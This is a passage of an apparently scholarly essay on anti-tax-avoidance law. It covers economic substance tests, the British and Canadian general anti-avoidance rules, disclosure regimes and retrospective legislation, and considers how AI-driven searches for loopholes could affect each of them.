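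Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for signs of AI in the text of complaints, such as unusually even sentence lengths and words that AI systems overuse. Among complaints not written on a court form, those with strong signs of AI had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for the others. They also came more often from people who had not appeared in the data before. Yet courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the rest. These may be the complaints of people who copied out a chatbot's draft with little editing, since a careful user would leave fewer signs. If so, the comparison is better evidence about careless use of AI than about how much AI could help a good claim.

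Wealthy litigants are also using better tools, and they still pay for the best lawyers. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest American law firms increased their revenue by 13 per cent in 2025, although their billable hours hardly grew. They cite an October 2026 test of AI agents on long legal tasks, in which the best model fully completed only about a quarter of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues work for a company that publishes other legal AI benchmarks, but a different organisation ran this test.

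To influence a standard, an occasional litigant needs a strong case, the means to take it through an appeal, and a reason to refuse a good offer. AI may soon make the appeal affordable, but a dealer offered the full $100,000 would still be sensible to accept. Galanter's remark about lawyers who share information suggests another use for AI. If claimants' lawyers pooled the facts and terms of their settlements, software could search them, and the eleventh dealer would learn that five others had been paid in full. Companies could resist by making confidentiality a condition of settlement.

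## Tests of economic substance and business purpose

Even a well-funded tax authority needs a legal ground to refuse a tax benefit to a company that has followed the words of the statute. American courts have had one since the 1930s. Under the economic substance test, they disregard a transaction that did not change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax. Under the business purpose test, they disregard one that the taxpayer had no substantial non-tax reason to enter. An actor with capable AI can write a business reason for almost any plan, but to pass the economic substance test it must actually change its economic position.

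### A company that lasted six days

Both tests grew out of a 1928 scheme. Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities, and she wanted to sell those shares at a large profit. The Second Circuit's *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934) explains that if United Mortgage sold the shares, it would owe tax on the gain, and Gregory would owe a surtax on the dividend when she took the money out.

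The Revenue Act of 1928 let a shareholder receive shares under "a plan of reorganization" without owing immediate tax. Its definition of a reorganisation covered any transfer by a company of part of its assets to another company, as long as the first company or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards.

Gregory's plan met each of these conditions, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). On 18 September 1928, she formed the Averill Corporation in Delaware. Three days later, United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its own shares to Gregory. On 24 September, she dissolved Averill and received its only assets, the Monitor shares. She sold them for $133,333.33, subtracted an allocated cost of $57,325.45 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88. The tax commissioner ignored Averill and treated the shares as a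 dividend from United Mortgage, which meant a surtax on their full value, with no deduction for cost.

The Board of Tax Appeals sided with Gregory because the new company and the transfers were real, and because a statute this detailed left little room to infer what else Congress might have wanted. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the Second Circuit, reversed. He agreed that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible, and that courts have less room to interpret a more detailed statute. But he held that a transaction could fit the dictionary definition of each term without being one Congress meant to cover. He reasoned that a sentence can mean more than its separate words, as a melody is more than its notes.

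The Supreme Court upheld Hand's result in January 1935. It held that a transfer counted only if it was part of a plan to reorganise a company's business, and Averill had no business and was never meant to have one. The justices expressly put Gregory's motive aside and asked whether her transaction was "the thing which the statute intended", so a memorandum on the commercial merits of Averill would have helped her little. To succeed, she would have had to give Averill a business to run and probably wait before selling the Monitor shares, risking a fall in their price.

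### What section 7701(o) requires

Over the following decades, American appeals courts disagreed about what a taxpayer had to show. According to the U.S. Tax Court's *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), some required both a real economic effect and a non-tax purpose, some accepted either, and others weighed a list of factors. Where either was enough, a company whose transaction had no economic effect could still win by persuading the judge that it had a business reason.

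Congress ended this disagreement in 2010 with section 7701(o) of the tax code. Where the economic substance doctrine is "relevant", a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose apart from that tax. Judges call the first requirement the objective test and the second the subjective test. Because a transaction must pass both, one with no economic effect apart from federal income tax now fails even if its purpose is well documented.

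Companies often point to an expected profit to pass these tests. Section 7701(o) allows a court to count that profit only if its present value, before tax but after fees, is substantial in relation to the present value of the tax saving. Congress did not define "substantial". If a judge would accept one-fifth, a plan that saves $10 million in tax needs an expected profit of $2 million after fees, or $3 million before paying advisers who charge $1 million. To expect $3 million from an investment that should return four percentage points a year more than it costs to finance, the company has to invest $75 million for a year and accept the risk that comes with that return. Software can produce a forecast of $3 million for free, but the IRS can compare the forecast with market prices.

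The company might try to meet this requirement with an investment it would have made anyway. If it attaches the plan to a $50 million bond portfolio that earns $2.5 million, the package has a profit equal to a quarter of the tax saving. In *Coltec Industries* (2006), a federal appeals court avoided this problem by examining only the step that produced the tax benefit.

A taxpayer who claims a benefit from a transaction without economic substance owes a penalty of 20 per cent of the underpaid tax, or 40 per cent if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the relevant facts. In *Patel*, the Tax Court required enough detail to alert the IRS to a possible dispute, not just "a clue that would intrigue the likes of Sherlock Holmes". The National Law Review's *Tax Court Confirms Codified Economic Substance Doctrine Requires Threshold Relevancy Determination* (2025) notes that the taxpayer must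 disclose the facts when filing the return, and that the penalty is one of strict liability. A taxpayer therefore cannot avoid it by showing that a lawyer approved the plan in good faith, as is possible with many other tax penalties. This removes one of the main uses of a written opinion, whether a lawyer or a machine wrote it.

### When the doctrine is relevant

Section 7701(o) does not define "relevant". It requires courts to decide whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant as if Congress had never enacted the section, and they disagree about how to do that.

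The leading appeals case is the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026). In June 2018, the telecoms company Liberty Global began to study a mismatch in the 2017 tax act. Some foreign companies counted as American-controlled, but their American shareholders owed current tax on certain income only if they still owned the shares on the last day of the tax year. Liberty Global planned to sell its stake in Telenet, a Belgian telecoms group, to its own British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion. The tax code treated such a gain as a dividend, up to the amount of the sold company's accumulated earnings, and let an American owner deduct the dividend. The plan would therefore work only if Telenet had large earnings that nobody would be taxed on.

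The group carried out the plan, which it called Project Soy, over four days in December 2018. The first three steps created $4.8 billion of earnings, as the tax code measures them, in Telenet's holding company. In these steps, the group issued profit certificates between its companies and reclassified subsidiaries so that debts between them came into existence for tax purposes. The fourth step was the sale. Because it took place before the end of the year, the new earnings escaped tax and sheltered the whole gain.

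In 2019 the US Treasury issued a regulation that closed the gap retroactively, from the start of 2018. Liberty Global at first complied, then filed an amended return and sued for a refund of nearly $110 million. The trial court struck down the regulation because the Treasury had not consulted the public, which left the economic substance doctrine as the government's main defence.

Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps had neither changed its economic position nor served any substantial non-tax purpose. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant, because it had complied with the code and used ordinary business steps, such as forming a company and choosing its tax classification. It lost by two votes to one in April 2026. Judge Murphy, for the majority, held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer mechanically uses the code to obtain a benefit Congress did not intend.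 He treated all four steps as one transaction, and warned that advisers would otherwise "inoculate" complex schemes by putting ordinary steps inside them. Software with a list of exempt steps could do that easily.

The Tax Court had taken a different approach in *Patel* five months earlier. It held that a court must separately decide whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant before applying its two tests. To decide this, the judges looked for cases in which courts had applied the doctrine to similar transactions. They found a line of insurance cases going back to 1960, including one with very similar facts.

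In August 2026, the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear *Liberty Global*, although three of its judges wanted to. Liberty Global would ordinarily have until mid-November to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The Tax Court has followed *Patel*. In May, it approved 40 per cent penalties against the owner of a metal-coating business (Bloomberg Tax, *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says*, 2026).

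The Tax Court's approach is easier for a searching actor to exploit. Software could list every kind of transaction to which courts have applied the doctrine and look for plans outside the list. The Tax Court added that judges remain as free as before to identify new contexts, but a new kind of scheme would still have a better chance. The Tenth Circuit's approach offers no such list because it depends on a judge's view of what Congress intended, which is often unclear. Intent was easy to judge in *Liberty Global* because the company never argued on appeal that Congress had wanted the result.

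### When a written reason fails or succeeds

*Patel* concerned Sunil Patel, a Texas eye surgeon who set up two small insurance companies to insure his own businesses. The businesses deducted the premiums, and a small insurer could elect to pay tax only on its investment income, so the premiums were not taxed up to an annual limit of $1.2 million through 2016 and $2.2 million in 2017. His advisers supplied extensive paperwork, including a business plan, an actuary's pricing reports and reinsurance contracts.

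The Tax Court found that a tax lawyer had written the business plan to justify a decision already made. In emails the court read, Patel's assistant asked "what the max is that we can pay into the captive", and the actuary changed the premiums on request. Patel kept his commercial policies, which covered many of the same risks for between $68,000 and $106,000 a year, or at most $424,000 over four years. In those four years, his businesses paid his own captive insurers just over $4.5 million. About half of those premiums went into a reinsurance pool, which returned much of the money within a year.

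AI could have helped Patel by drafting the business plan before the decision, producing a more convincing actuarial report and warning his assistant against writing that email. But it could not have changed the price of commercial insurance or the route the money took. The Tax Court held that failing the objective test was enough to decide the question, so Patel would probably have lost even with perfect records.

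United Parcel Service (UPS) won a tax case in 2001 although the trial judge had not believed its reasons for the arrangement at issue. UPS covered each parcel for up to $100 without charge, and shippers paid 25 cents for every further $100 of declared value. In 1984, they paid about $100 million for this extra cover, while claims came to about $22 million. By then, UPS had arranged for an American insurer to take on the risk and pass it, with most of the money, to a reinsurer in Bermuda. UPS had founded the reinsurer and given nearly all of its shares to UPS shareholders, so the profit reached them without appearing on UPS's tax return.

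UPS said it had made the arrangement partly because it feared breaking state insurance laws. The Tax Court rejected its reasons and called the arrangement a sham, but an appeals court reversed that decision. The U.S. Tax Court now cites the case as one where the taxpayer had "both real economic effects and a business purpose". The effects were real because the American insurer had become liable for claims and UPS had given up the income. To find a business purpose, the appeals court required little more than that the arrangement belong to a genuine business that sought profit. UPS's owners gave up much less than UPS did, since they also owned the reinsurer. Someone searching for loopholes would look for structures like this, which greatly change the taxpayer's position but hardly affect its owners.

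Making justifications easier to produce also makes honest ones less useful as evidence. Suppose that half the transactions a court sees are genuine, and that 90 per cent of genuine ones and 30 per cent of shams come with a persuasive memorandum written at the time. A judge who sees such a memorandum should think the transaction 75 per cent likely to be genuine. If AI raises the share of shams with such a memorandum to 90 per cent, the likelihood falls to 50 per cent, the same as before the judge read it. Demand for such documents doesn't depend on AI. *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS' 10th Circ. Win* (Federico and Marshall, 2026), an article for lawyers, appeared fifteen days after the *Liberty Global* decision.

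Records of the search for a tax plan may be better evidence than the final memorandum. Liberty Global's documents referred to a "last day of year rule/mismatch", and the company carried out the sixteenth version of Project Soy. An automated search would leave far more records, such as the instructions to the software, the rejected plans and their ranking by tax saved. Legal privilege might protect some of these if lawyers ran the search. A company could also keep no logs, or tell the software to write a business case first. But it would still have to explain to a judge why an ordinary business aim needed four unusual steps in four days. If it destroyed records after the IRS asked for them, it would be concealing facts, and so moving from avoidance towards evasion.

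### The British and Canadian rules

Britain and Canada have general anti-avoidance rules, statutory standards that let tax authorities cancel the tax benefit of abusive arrangements. Britain's 2013 rule applies to arrangements that have a tax advantage as one of their main purposes, so a company gains little on this test by also documenting a commercial purpose. The arrangements must also be abusive, meaning they "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax provisions.

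Under Britain's double reasonableness test, a judge who thinks a scheme unreasonable must still let it stand if other people could reasonably take the opposite view. If one in three competent, honest experts would defend a scheme, it might fail a single test of reasonableness but should survive the double one. The company therefore has to show only that a reasonable person could defend the scheme, and software is good at producing defences.

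The British rule has two features that make this harder. First, the tax authority must normally get an opinion from members of an independent panel of experts before applying the rule, and a court must take that opinion into account. The panel can distinguish a fluent defence from one that experts would actually hold. In its first published opinion, in 2017, it found against a scheme that rewarded directors with gold bullion. Second, the statute lists signs of abuse, including contrived or abnormal steps and an intention to exploit shortcomings in the law. A plan that software found by searching for gaps would usually show that intention.

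Canada has had a general rule against tax avoidance since 1988 and strengthened it in 2024. The rule used to exempt transactions whose primary purpose was something other than saving tax. Now it can apply if saving tax was one of the main purposes, so also having a commercial purpose is a much weaker defence. The authority must still show that the transaction misused or abused the tax provisions, but a significant lack of economic substance now tends to indicate abuse. One sign of this lack is an expected tax benefit larger than the expected non-tax return. A company whose plan saves $10 million in tax would need an expected non-tax return of at least $10 million to avoid that sign, five times the $2 million in the American example.

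| | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Substantial non-tax purpose required | Rule applies if tax was a main purpose | Rule applies if tax was a main purpose |
| Economic effect | Required | One circumstance among many | Lack of it tends to indicate abuse |
| Outside check before use | None | Advisory panel | None in the statute |
| Penalty | 20 or 40 per cent of underpaid tax | 60 per cent of the tax advantage | 25 per cent of the tax benefit |

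Canadian taxpayers can avoid the penalty by disclosing the transaction, while disclosure only halves the American rate. Tax treaties often contain a related standard, the principal purpose test, which can deny a treaty benefit if obtaining it was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement.

### Objections to the tests

Judge Eid, who dissented in *Liberty Global*, objected that the word "relevant" in the statute would add nothing if the economic substance doctrine applied whenever a transaction failed the two tests. She also noted that Congress often grants tax benefits to encourage some activity or to make tax easier to collect. In her view, a court that looks only for the purpose of a provision gives the government "a blank check" to attack transactions it dislikes.

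The majority's best reply is also textual. Since *Gregory*, courts had disregarded transactions that complied with the letter of the code, and section 7701(o) defines economic substance as the doctrine those courts had developed. A judge who follows that section's words must therefore sometimes refuse to follow the words of other sections. Eid accepts that the doctrine exists but disagrees about which transactions it covers. The majority also allowed for benefits that Congress deliberately granted. It distinguished *Summa Holdings*, the case of the Roth accounts that owned export companies, because Congress had explicitly authorised such companies to do business without economic substance.

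Taxpayers' groups mainly complain that nobody can know when the doctrine applies. The National Taxpayers Union (2026), in a brief asking for a rehearing, accused the IRS of refusing to publish guidelines and choosing "regulation by litigation". The law firm Davis Polk (2026) wrote that the *Liberty Global* decision failed to give meaningful guidance. The complaint is fair, but a list of safe transactions would help an actor searching for loopholes as much as an honest company. Such an actor could combine the listed steps to avoid tax, as Liberty Global tried to do with steps that a congressional report had described as basic.

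The objection that the ruling threatens ordinary planning is harder to dismiss. Alston & Bird's *Liberty Global* (2026) warns that the ruling puts at risk any planning that relies on the literal operation of detailed provisions. Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* (2026) reports that business groups fear challenges to routine transactions. The Tenth Circuit did not decide whether a basic transaction on its own is exempt from the doctrine, so a company that simply funds a subsidiary with debt rather than shares has no firm assurance from that court, though nothing in the ruling suggests it would lose. Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026) quotes a lawyer for the National Taxpayers Union who expects the IRS to use the doctrine more aggressively. He sides with taxpayers, but the IRS would have good reason to do this after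 winning an important case.

Some defenders of the ruling think a taxpayer would gain little by winning the dispute over relevance. Federal Tax Procedure Blog's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) argues that the older judge-made doctrine applies whatever "relevant" means. It argues that the penalty would apply too, because the penalty also covers transactions that fail "any similar rule of law".

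### Costs and effects

Weisbach's later paper, *An Economic Analysis of Anti-Tax-Avoidance Doctrines* (2002), treats tightening these doctrines as one way to raise revenue among others, such as raising tax rates, and compares them by the waste each causes per extra dollar collected. If raising rates wastes 30 cents per extra dollar and tightening a doctrine wastes 10, the government should tighten the doctrine first, until both waste the same amount per extra dollar.

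On this reasoning, a weak test can do more harm than no test. Suppose a scheme saves a company $10 million in tax, and courts will accept it if the company spends $3 million on real changes it doesn't otherwise want. The company makes the changes and keeps $7 million. The government collects no more tax than it would without the test, and the $3 million is wasted. If the changes cost $12 million, the company drops the scheme and pays the tax. AI could make such a scheme profitable again by searching many structures for a cheaper change that a court would accept. A fixed requirement, such as keeping a company open for a year, costs the same whether the scheme saves $1 million or $1 billion, so it fails against the largest schemes. The American and Canadian comparisons of profit with tax benefit avoid this weakness because the profit needed to satisfy them rises with the tax saved.

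The amount of avoidance the tests prevent is hard to measure because schemes that nobody tries leave no record. When Congress enacted section 7701(o), its Joint Committee on Taxation forecast that the section and its penalties would raise about $4.5 billion over ten years. The law also applied to all American taxpayers at once, so researchers have no obvious comparison group.

The IRS was also slow to use the statute. Until 2022, its examiners needed a senior executive's approval before they could raise the doctrine. *Tenth Circuit Upholds Controversial Application of the Economic Substance Doctrine*, by McElroy, Forst and colleagues, describes *Liberty Global* as the first federal appeals decision on the 2010 text, which came 16 years after Congress passed it. For most of that time, companies could reasonably doubt that the IRS would use the doctrine against them, so their behaviour then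 is weak evidence of how much a well-enforced test would deter them.

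## Disclosure duties and retrospective law

A tax authority can apply an economic substance test or a general anti-avoidance rule only to a scheme it has found. Several countries therefore have mandatory disclosure rules, which require advisers or taxpayers to report certain schemes when they sell or use them. A government that learns of a scheme early can stop it with a new law. If that law also changes the tax on past transactions, it is retrospective, and the scheme's users lose savings they thought were safe.

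### Which schemes people must report

The United States introduced the first such duty in 1984, according to *Indicator deep dive* (Michel, 2026), an article for the campaign group Tax Justice Network. At first only promoters, the advisers who sold tax shelters, had to report. From 2000, taxpayers also had to report "listed transactions", which the IRS has identified as tax avoidance. They later had to report any transaction with certain warning signs, now called hallmarks. Canada, South Africa and the United Kingdom also use hallmarks.

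Some hallmarks concern how an adviser sells a scheme, such as requiring the client to keep it secret or to pay a fee that rises with the tax saved. Others concern what the scheme does, such as turning highly taxed income into a capital gain. A secrecy clause can alert the authority to a kind of scheme it has never seen, but an adviser can easily drop the clause. An adviser can't remove the conversion of income into capital gains without defeating the scheme's purpose.

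The American rules on small captive insurers, like the ones Sunil Patel owned, show how a hallmark can be hard to avoid. According to Journal of Accountancy's *District court upholds final microcaptive reporting regulations*, an owner must report a captive as a listed transaction if the insured business or related parties hold at least 20 per cent of it, it has passed money back to them untaxed, for instance as a loan, and its claims and related expenses come to less than 30 per cent of premiums over ten years. A milder category, the "transaction of interest", covers captives with the same ownership that either pass money back in this way or have a claims ratio below 60 per cent. An owner could avoid both categories by passing no money back untaxed and paying out 61 per cent of premiums, but the captive would then behave much more like a real insurer and lose most of its tax advantage.

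The fines for silence are small beside the savings. A company that fails to report a listed transaction can owe up to $200,000, according to Flaster Greenberg's *Micro captive insurance companies not listed transactions*. One of the better schemes in the example with 100 schemes saves $10 million and has a 40 per cent chance of losing in court. If the economic substance penalty applies, it is 40 per cent, or 20 per cent with disclosure. A company that discloses then has an expected cost of 0.4 × 1.2 × $10 million, or $4.8 million. A company that stays silent and is found out faces 0.4 × 1.4 × $10 million plus the fine, or $5.8 million, so it gains from silence if it thinks the chance of discovery is below about 83 per cent. If the penalty were 40 per cent in both cases, that threshold would rise to about 97 per cent, so the lower penalty encourages disclosure far more than the fine does.

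### American listed transactions in court

For years the IRS added schemes to its list simply by publishing a notice. In 2007, it listed certain employee-benefit trusts that held cash-value life insurance policies. Mann Construction, a Michigan builder, set up such a trust, deducted the premiums and did not report it. The IRS fined the company $10,000 and its two owners a little less each.

They sued, and in 2022 a federal appeals court ruled for them (Tax Notes, *Sixth Circuit Holds IRS Didn’t Comply With APA in Issuing Notice*, 2022). American agencies must usually publish a proposal and consider public comments before creating a binding duty, and the IRS had not done so. It argued that the notice merely interpreted a statute, but the judges replied that nobody had to report these trusts until the notice required it. Caplin & Drysdale's *Obtaining refunds of section 6707A and section 6707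 penalties* counts 36 listing notices and six notices on transactions of interest that the ruling called into question.

The rules on captive insurers followed a similar course. The IRS issued a notice in 2016, and CIC Services, a firm that helps businesses run captives, challenged it. The Supreme Court allowed the challenge to proceed in 2021, and a trial court struck down the notice the next year. The IRS then proposed formal regulations, received more than 100 comments and published the final version in January 2025, more than eight years after the notice. A list that takes this long to update would do little to deter a company that could design a new scheme in a week.

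The new regulations have also faced challenges in court. In March 2026, a federal court in Tennessee upheld them. The next month, a court in Texas struck down the part that made some captives listed transactions, because the IRS had no evidence that most arrangements meeting its tests avoided tax, according to Bloomberg Tax's *U.S. District Court Vacates IRS Listed Transaction Rule for Micro-Captive Insurance Arrangements* (2026). Both courts upheld the milder "transaction of interest" category, and so did a third in June, as Captive International's *IRS micro-captive ‘transaction of interest’ rules upheld in Ryan LLC case* (2026) reports. The government is defending the regulations in two appeals. In September it asked the Sixth Circuit to affirm the Tennessee ruling, as Kostro's *IRS Asks 6th Circ. To Uphold Revamped Microcaptive Rules* (2026) reports, and in October it asked the Fifth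 Circuit to restore the rule the Texas court struck down.

If the Texas court is right, the IRS must know a good deal about a type of scheme before listing it, which makes it much harder to list a scheme with few users and no court decisions. The "transaction of interest" category suits new schemes better, since the IRS need only show a potential for avoidance.

### The British and European schemes

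Britain's Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) regime began in 2004. According to *DOTAS VADR consultation 2014* (2014), from the British tax authority HMRC, people must disclose a scheme if it has a hallmark, might be expected to produce a tax advantage, and has that advantage as one of its main expected benefits. The promoter usually has to report the scheme within five days of making it available. HMRC then issues a reference number, which the promoter must pass on to clients, so HMRC can learn how the scheme works and who uses it.

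HMRC warns that a scheme reference number does not mean approval. Some promoters never disclose at all, and since June 2021 HMRC has been able to give numbers to schemes it discovers itself. Orbitax's *UK HMRC United Kingdom Updates Guidance on Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes* describes new guidance on penalties that HMRC determines itself, from 18 March 2026. The government has also proposed making failure to disclose a crime. HMRC's staff manual page *AHP3400* tells officials they may find avoidance that was "quite correctly" not disclosed because it falls outside every hallmark. An actor searching for loopholes would test each plan against the hallmarks and keep those that fall outside all of them.

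In 2015 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, recommended disclosure rules as best practice in its project against profit shifting. Michel writes that very few countries adopted them until the European Union passed a directive known as DAC6. It requires advisers and other intermediaries, or sometimes taxpayers, to report cross-border arrangements that have any of its listed features, called hallmarks. These are broad, and Mondaq's *Recasting DAC* notes that they catch ordinary commercial transactions, particularly reorganisations within a corporate group. Reporting such transactions costs businesses money and gives officials more to read, which could help a real scheme escape attention.

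In June 2026, the European Commission proposed cutting back DAC6. Mondaq's *The Recast Directive On Administrative Cooperation* explains that the proposal would delete the hallmarks on secrecy, contingent fees and standardised documents, on the grounds that they have led to too much reporting and done little against avoidance. It would also exempt about 3,000 multinational groups that already face a 15 per cent global minimum tax, saving them about €300 million a year. Mondaq's *European Commission Proposal For A Recast Of The Directive On Administrative Cooperation* puts the total cost of DAC6 at up to €340 million a year, so most of it seems to fall on these groups.

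The exemption would cover the companies best able to search for loopholes. The Commission expects the minimum tax to remove their incentive, but a group that cuts its rate from 25 to 15 per cent on €100 million of profit still saves €10 million. The proposal would also start the reporting period only when someone takes the first binding step, and extend it from 30 days to 90. Liberty Global carried out all of Project Soy in four days. In November 2026 the changes still needed the member states' unanimous approval, according to Loyens & Loeff's *EU Tax Simplification Series #1* (2026).

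### When nobody sells the scheme

Michel also reports a decline in mandatory reporting of avoidance schemes while AI is creating new difficulties for tax transparency. The November 2026 data come from the Tax Justice Network's Corporate Tax Haven Index, which scores countries on their laws, so the decline cannot show whether companies are using more schemes.

AI creates a difficulty for any regime that depends mainly on promoters. A company that finds a scheme with its own software signs no secrecy clause and pays no contingent fee. The developer of a general AI system is hard to class as a promoter, because it neither designs nor markets the scheme and may not know that a customer's questions led to one. Both British and EU rules can put the duty on the taxpayer instead, and HMRC's *Disclosure of tax avoidance schemes* covers the systems that users should have for spotting schemes they must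 report themselves. But the company then has to recognise that its own plan is reportable and tell the authority, knowing that no adviser or fellow client is likely to do so first.

How much the authority loses depends on whether companies find the same schemes. If 50 companies use one scheme and each has only a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the authority will almost certainly hear of it, since the chance that all 50 stay silent is about 0.5 per cent. If each company has its own scheme, the authority will hear of about five of the 50. Software that tailors a plan to each client's affairs would move avoidance towards the second case.

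The British government is seeking wider powers over digital records, which might help an official who is already examining a company. IBTimes UK's *UK HMRC Could Ask AI Platforms to Hand Over Taxpayer's Tax Chat Records* reports that the draft does not mention AI but might cover records of how someone used AI to calculate tax. HMRC would still need a lawful basis for each request, so the power would not replace the early warning from a promoter's report.

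### Changing the law after the event

Early warning is most useful to a government that is willing to act on it, and Britain has sometimes acted retrospectively. In December 2004, a minister told Parliament that the government would close schemes for avoiding tax on pay, if necessary with effect from that day. Parliament passed a law backdated in this way in 2006.

The 2008 Finance Act applied much further back. British residents had been routing their earnings through partnerships on the Isle of Man, whose members were the trustees of trusts set up for the same residents. They claimed that a treaty meant to prevent double taxation exempted the income from British tax, although it was hardly taxed anywhere else. Parliament declared that the law had never allowed this. Robert Huitson, who had used the scheme, argued that the change violated his right to property under the European Convention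 on Human Rights. He lost in the Court of Appeal in 2011, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected his application in 2015. The British judges gave weight to the purpose of the treaty and to a similar retrospective law of 1987, which should have warned users what Parliament might do.

In 2012, the government took only months to act against a tax scheme that a bank, later identified as Barclays, had disclosed. The scheme was meant to make the profit from buying back the bank's own debt tax-free. If a bank owes £100 million and buys the debt back for £80 million, it makes a £20 million profit, which would normally be taxable. In February, ministers announced a law against the scheme, backdated to 1 December 2011. They said that this and the closure of a second scheme would protect more than £500 million in tax. Barclays had signed a code in which banks promised not to engage in tax avoidance,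 so it could hardly claim surprise. But the case gives other companies a reason not to disclose their schemes, because disclosure led to Barclays losing the tax saving.

American law allows retrospective taxes within limits. In 1986, Congress let estates deduct half the proceeds of selling a company's shares to its employee stock ownership plan, without requiring that the deceased had ever owned the shares. Jerry Carlton, an executor, bought $11.2 million of shares in the telephone company MCI and sold them to its plan two days later for $10.6 million. He lost about $630,000 on the shares but reduced the estate's tax by $2.5 million. Congress had expected the deduction to cost about $300 million over five years, but it could have cost $7 billion. In December 1987, Congress added the ownership requirement and backdated it.

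In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the change, although Carlton had relied on the statute as written. The majority required a legitimate purpose and rational means, and noted that Congress had acted promptly and reached back only a little over a year. Justice O'Connor wrote separately that a retroactive period longer than the year before the legislative session that enacted the law would raise serious constitutional questions.

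### How likely closure has to be

Retrospective closure deters a company only if the company thinks it likely enough. In the earlier example, a company that could predict the courts expected about $5 million from each of its better schemes. Suppose a scheme also costs $1 million to set up. If a retrospective law takes back the saving and nothing else, the company is out of pocket by the $1 million. With a chance *r* of closure, it expects to make (1 − *r*) × $5 million − $1 million, which is positive until *r* reaches 80 per cent. In general, closure deters a company when

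*r* > (*V* − *k*) / (*V* + *P*)

where *V* is the expected gain without closure, *k* is the set-up cost, and *P* is any penalty on top of the lost saving. The table shows how high the chance of closure must be for different set-up costs. The penalty is 40 per cent of the $10 million of tax, or $4 million.

| Set-up cost | No penalty | $4 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 80 per cent | 44 per cent |
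| $100,000 | 98 per cent | 54 per cent |
| $20,000 | 99.6 per cent | 55 per cent |

When AI makes schemes cheaper to set up, closure without a penalty hardly deters companies, because they have almost nothing to lose by trying, but a penalty still deters them. Carlton paid no penalty, but his loss on the shares was in effect a large set-up cost. By the same formula, closure would have deterred him only if he had thought it at least 75 per cent likely.

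Legislatures would struggle to reach such figures, because closing 80 per cent of the 25 better schemes would mean acting against 20 of them. If the company could tell which five would survive, it could use only those and make $20 million. The authority must also learn of the schemes. If it hears of 60 per cent of them, closing all of those is not enough without a penalty, but closing three-quarters of them would be enough with a $4 million penalty.

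The law must also reach back far enough to remove the profit. Suppose a scheme brings in its $5 million evenly over five years, and Congress closes it at the end of the third year but reaches back only one year. The company keeps $2 million from the first two years, so it profits by $1 million even if it knew from the start that closure was certain.

### Fair notice and the loan charge

The main objection to retrospective law is that people should be able to find out what the law is before they act. Defenders reply that someone who received a clear warning had that chance. This reply is fairly strong for the bank in 2012 and for anyone who used a pay scheme after the 2004 statement. But a minister who warned that the government might reverse any tax result it disliked would leave everyone unsure of the law. In 2011 the British government tried to limit this problem by promising to backdate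 tax changes to before their announcement only in wholly exceptional cases.

The loan charge shows how badly closing a loophole retrospectively can go when the people affected are poorly advised. Employers and agencies had paid workers partly in "loans" that nobody expected them to repay, to avoid income tax. The charge, which the government announced in 2016, taxed every such loan still outstanding in April 2019 as income of a single year. HM Treasury's *Government response to the Loan Charge Review 2025* (2025) says the courts had ruled that such schemes did not work, most notably in a 2017 case about Rangers football club. But critics objected that the charge covered years in which HMRC had never opened an enquiry, and that adding the loans together was unfair.

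A worker who received £15,000 in taxed wages and £20,000 in loans each year for five years, for example, would have owed £20,000 in income tax on the loans if they had been taxed each year at 20 per cent. Because the charge put all £100,000 into 2018–19, much of it fell into the 40 per cent band and the worker lost part of the tax-free allowance, so the bill came to about £37,000.

A first review, by Lord Morse in 2019, led the government to exempt loans made before December 2010, among other changes. A second, by the tax adviser Ray McCann, concluded in 2025 that grievance and mistrust were keeping people from settling. The minister responsible wrote that he had heard of "struggle and anxiety". He accepted that some users had not been properly informed of the risks and that HMRC had made mistakes, but maintained that they still owed the tax. The government agreed to calculate the tax by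 the year in which people received the loans, and to write off interest, part of the promoters' fees and the first £5,000. It expected most individuals to owe at least 50 per cent less, and about 30 per cent to owe nothing.

These terms were probably necessary, but they make future closures less credible. LITRG (2026), a British group concerned with the taxes of people on low incomes, objects that the offer excludes people who had already settled or paid in full. People who held out did better than those who complied. A company that expected to keep half of its $5 million through a similar compromise would still make $1.5 million after set-up costs, even if closure were certain.

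The charge could not have deterred workers who knew nothing about it when they signed up. But a company whose software searches the whole tax code for loopholes can also have it read ministers' warnings and rank schemes partly by how likely they are to be closed. Retrospective law is therefore fairer and more effective against such a company than against a worker who trusted an agency.

A penalty that Parliament creates after the event is harder to defend than a backdated tax, because it punishes people for something the law allowed at the time. A legislature could avoid this by enacting the penalty in advance for any scheme of a described kind that it later closes, and exempting users who had disclosed the scheme. In the example with a $1 million set-up cost, a 44 per cent chance of closure would then deter a company that stayed silent, while one that disclosed would lose only the saving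 and its costs if the scheme were closed. The exemption would also give a company in Barclays' position a better reason to disclose.

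## Machine-made commands for each situation

In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2015), law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett propose a law whose exact requirements each person receives just before she acts. They call such a command a micro-directive and claim that it will provide "the benefits of both rules and standards without the costs of either". Their proposal is almost the opposite of retrospective law, which reaches a company only after it has acted.

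Lawmakers would state a general goal, much as they do when they write a standard. A predictive system would turn that goal into a vast number of simple commands and send each person the one that fits her circumstances. Lawmakers would then no longer have to choose between rules and standards.

### A speed limit for one driver

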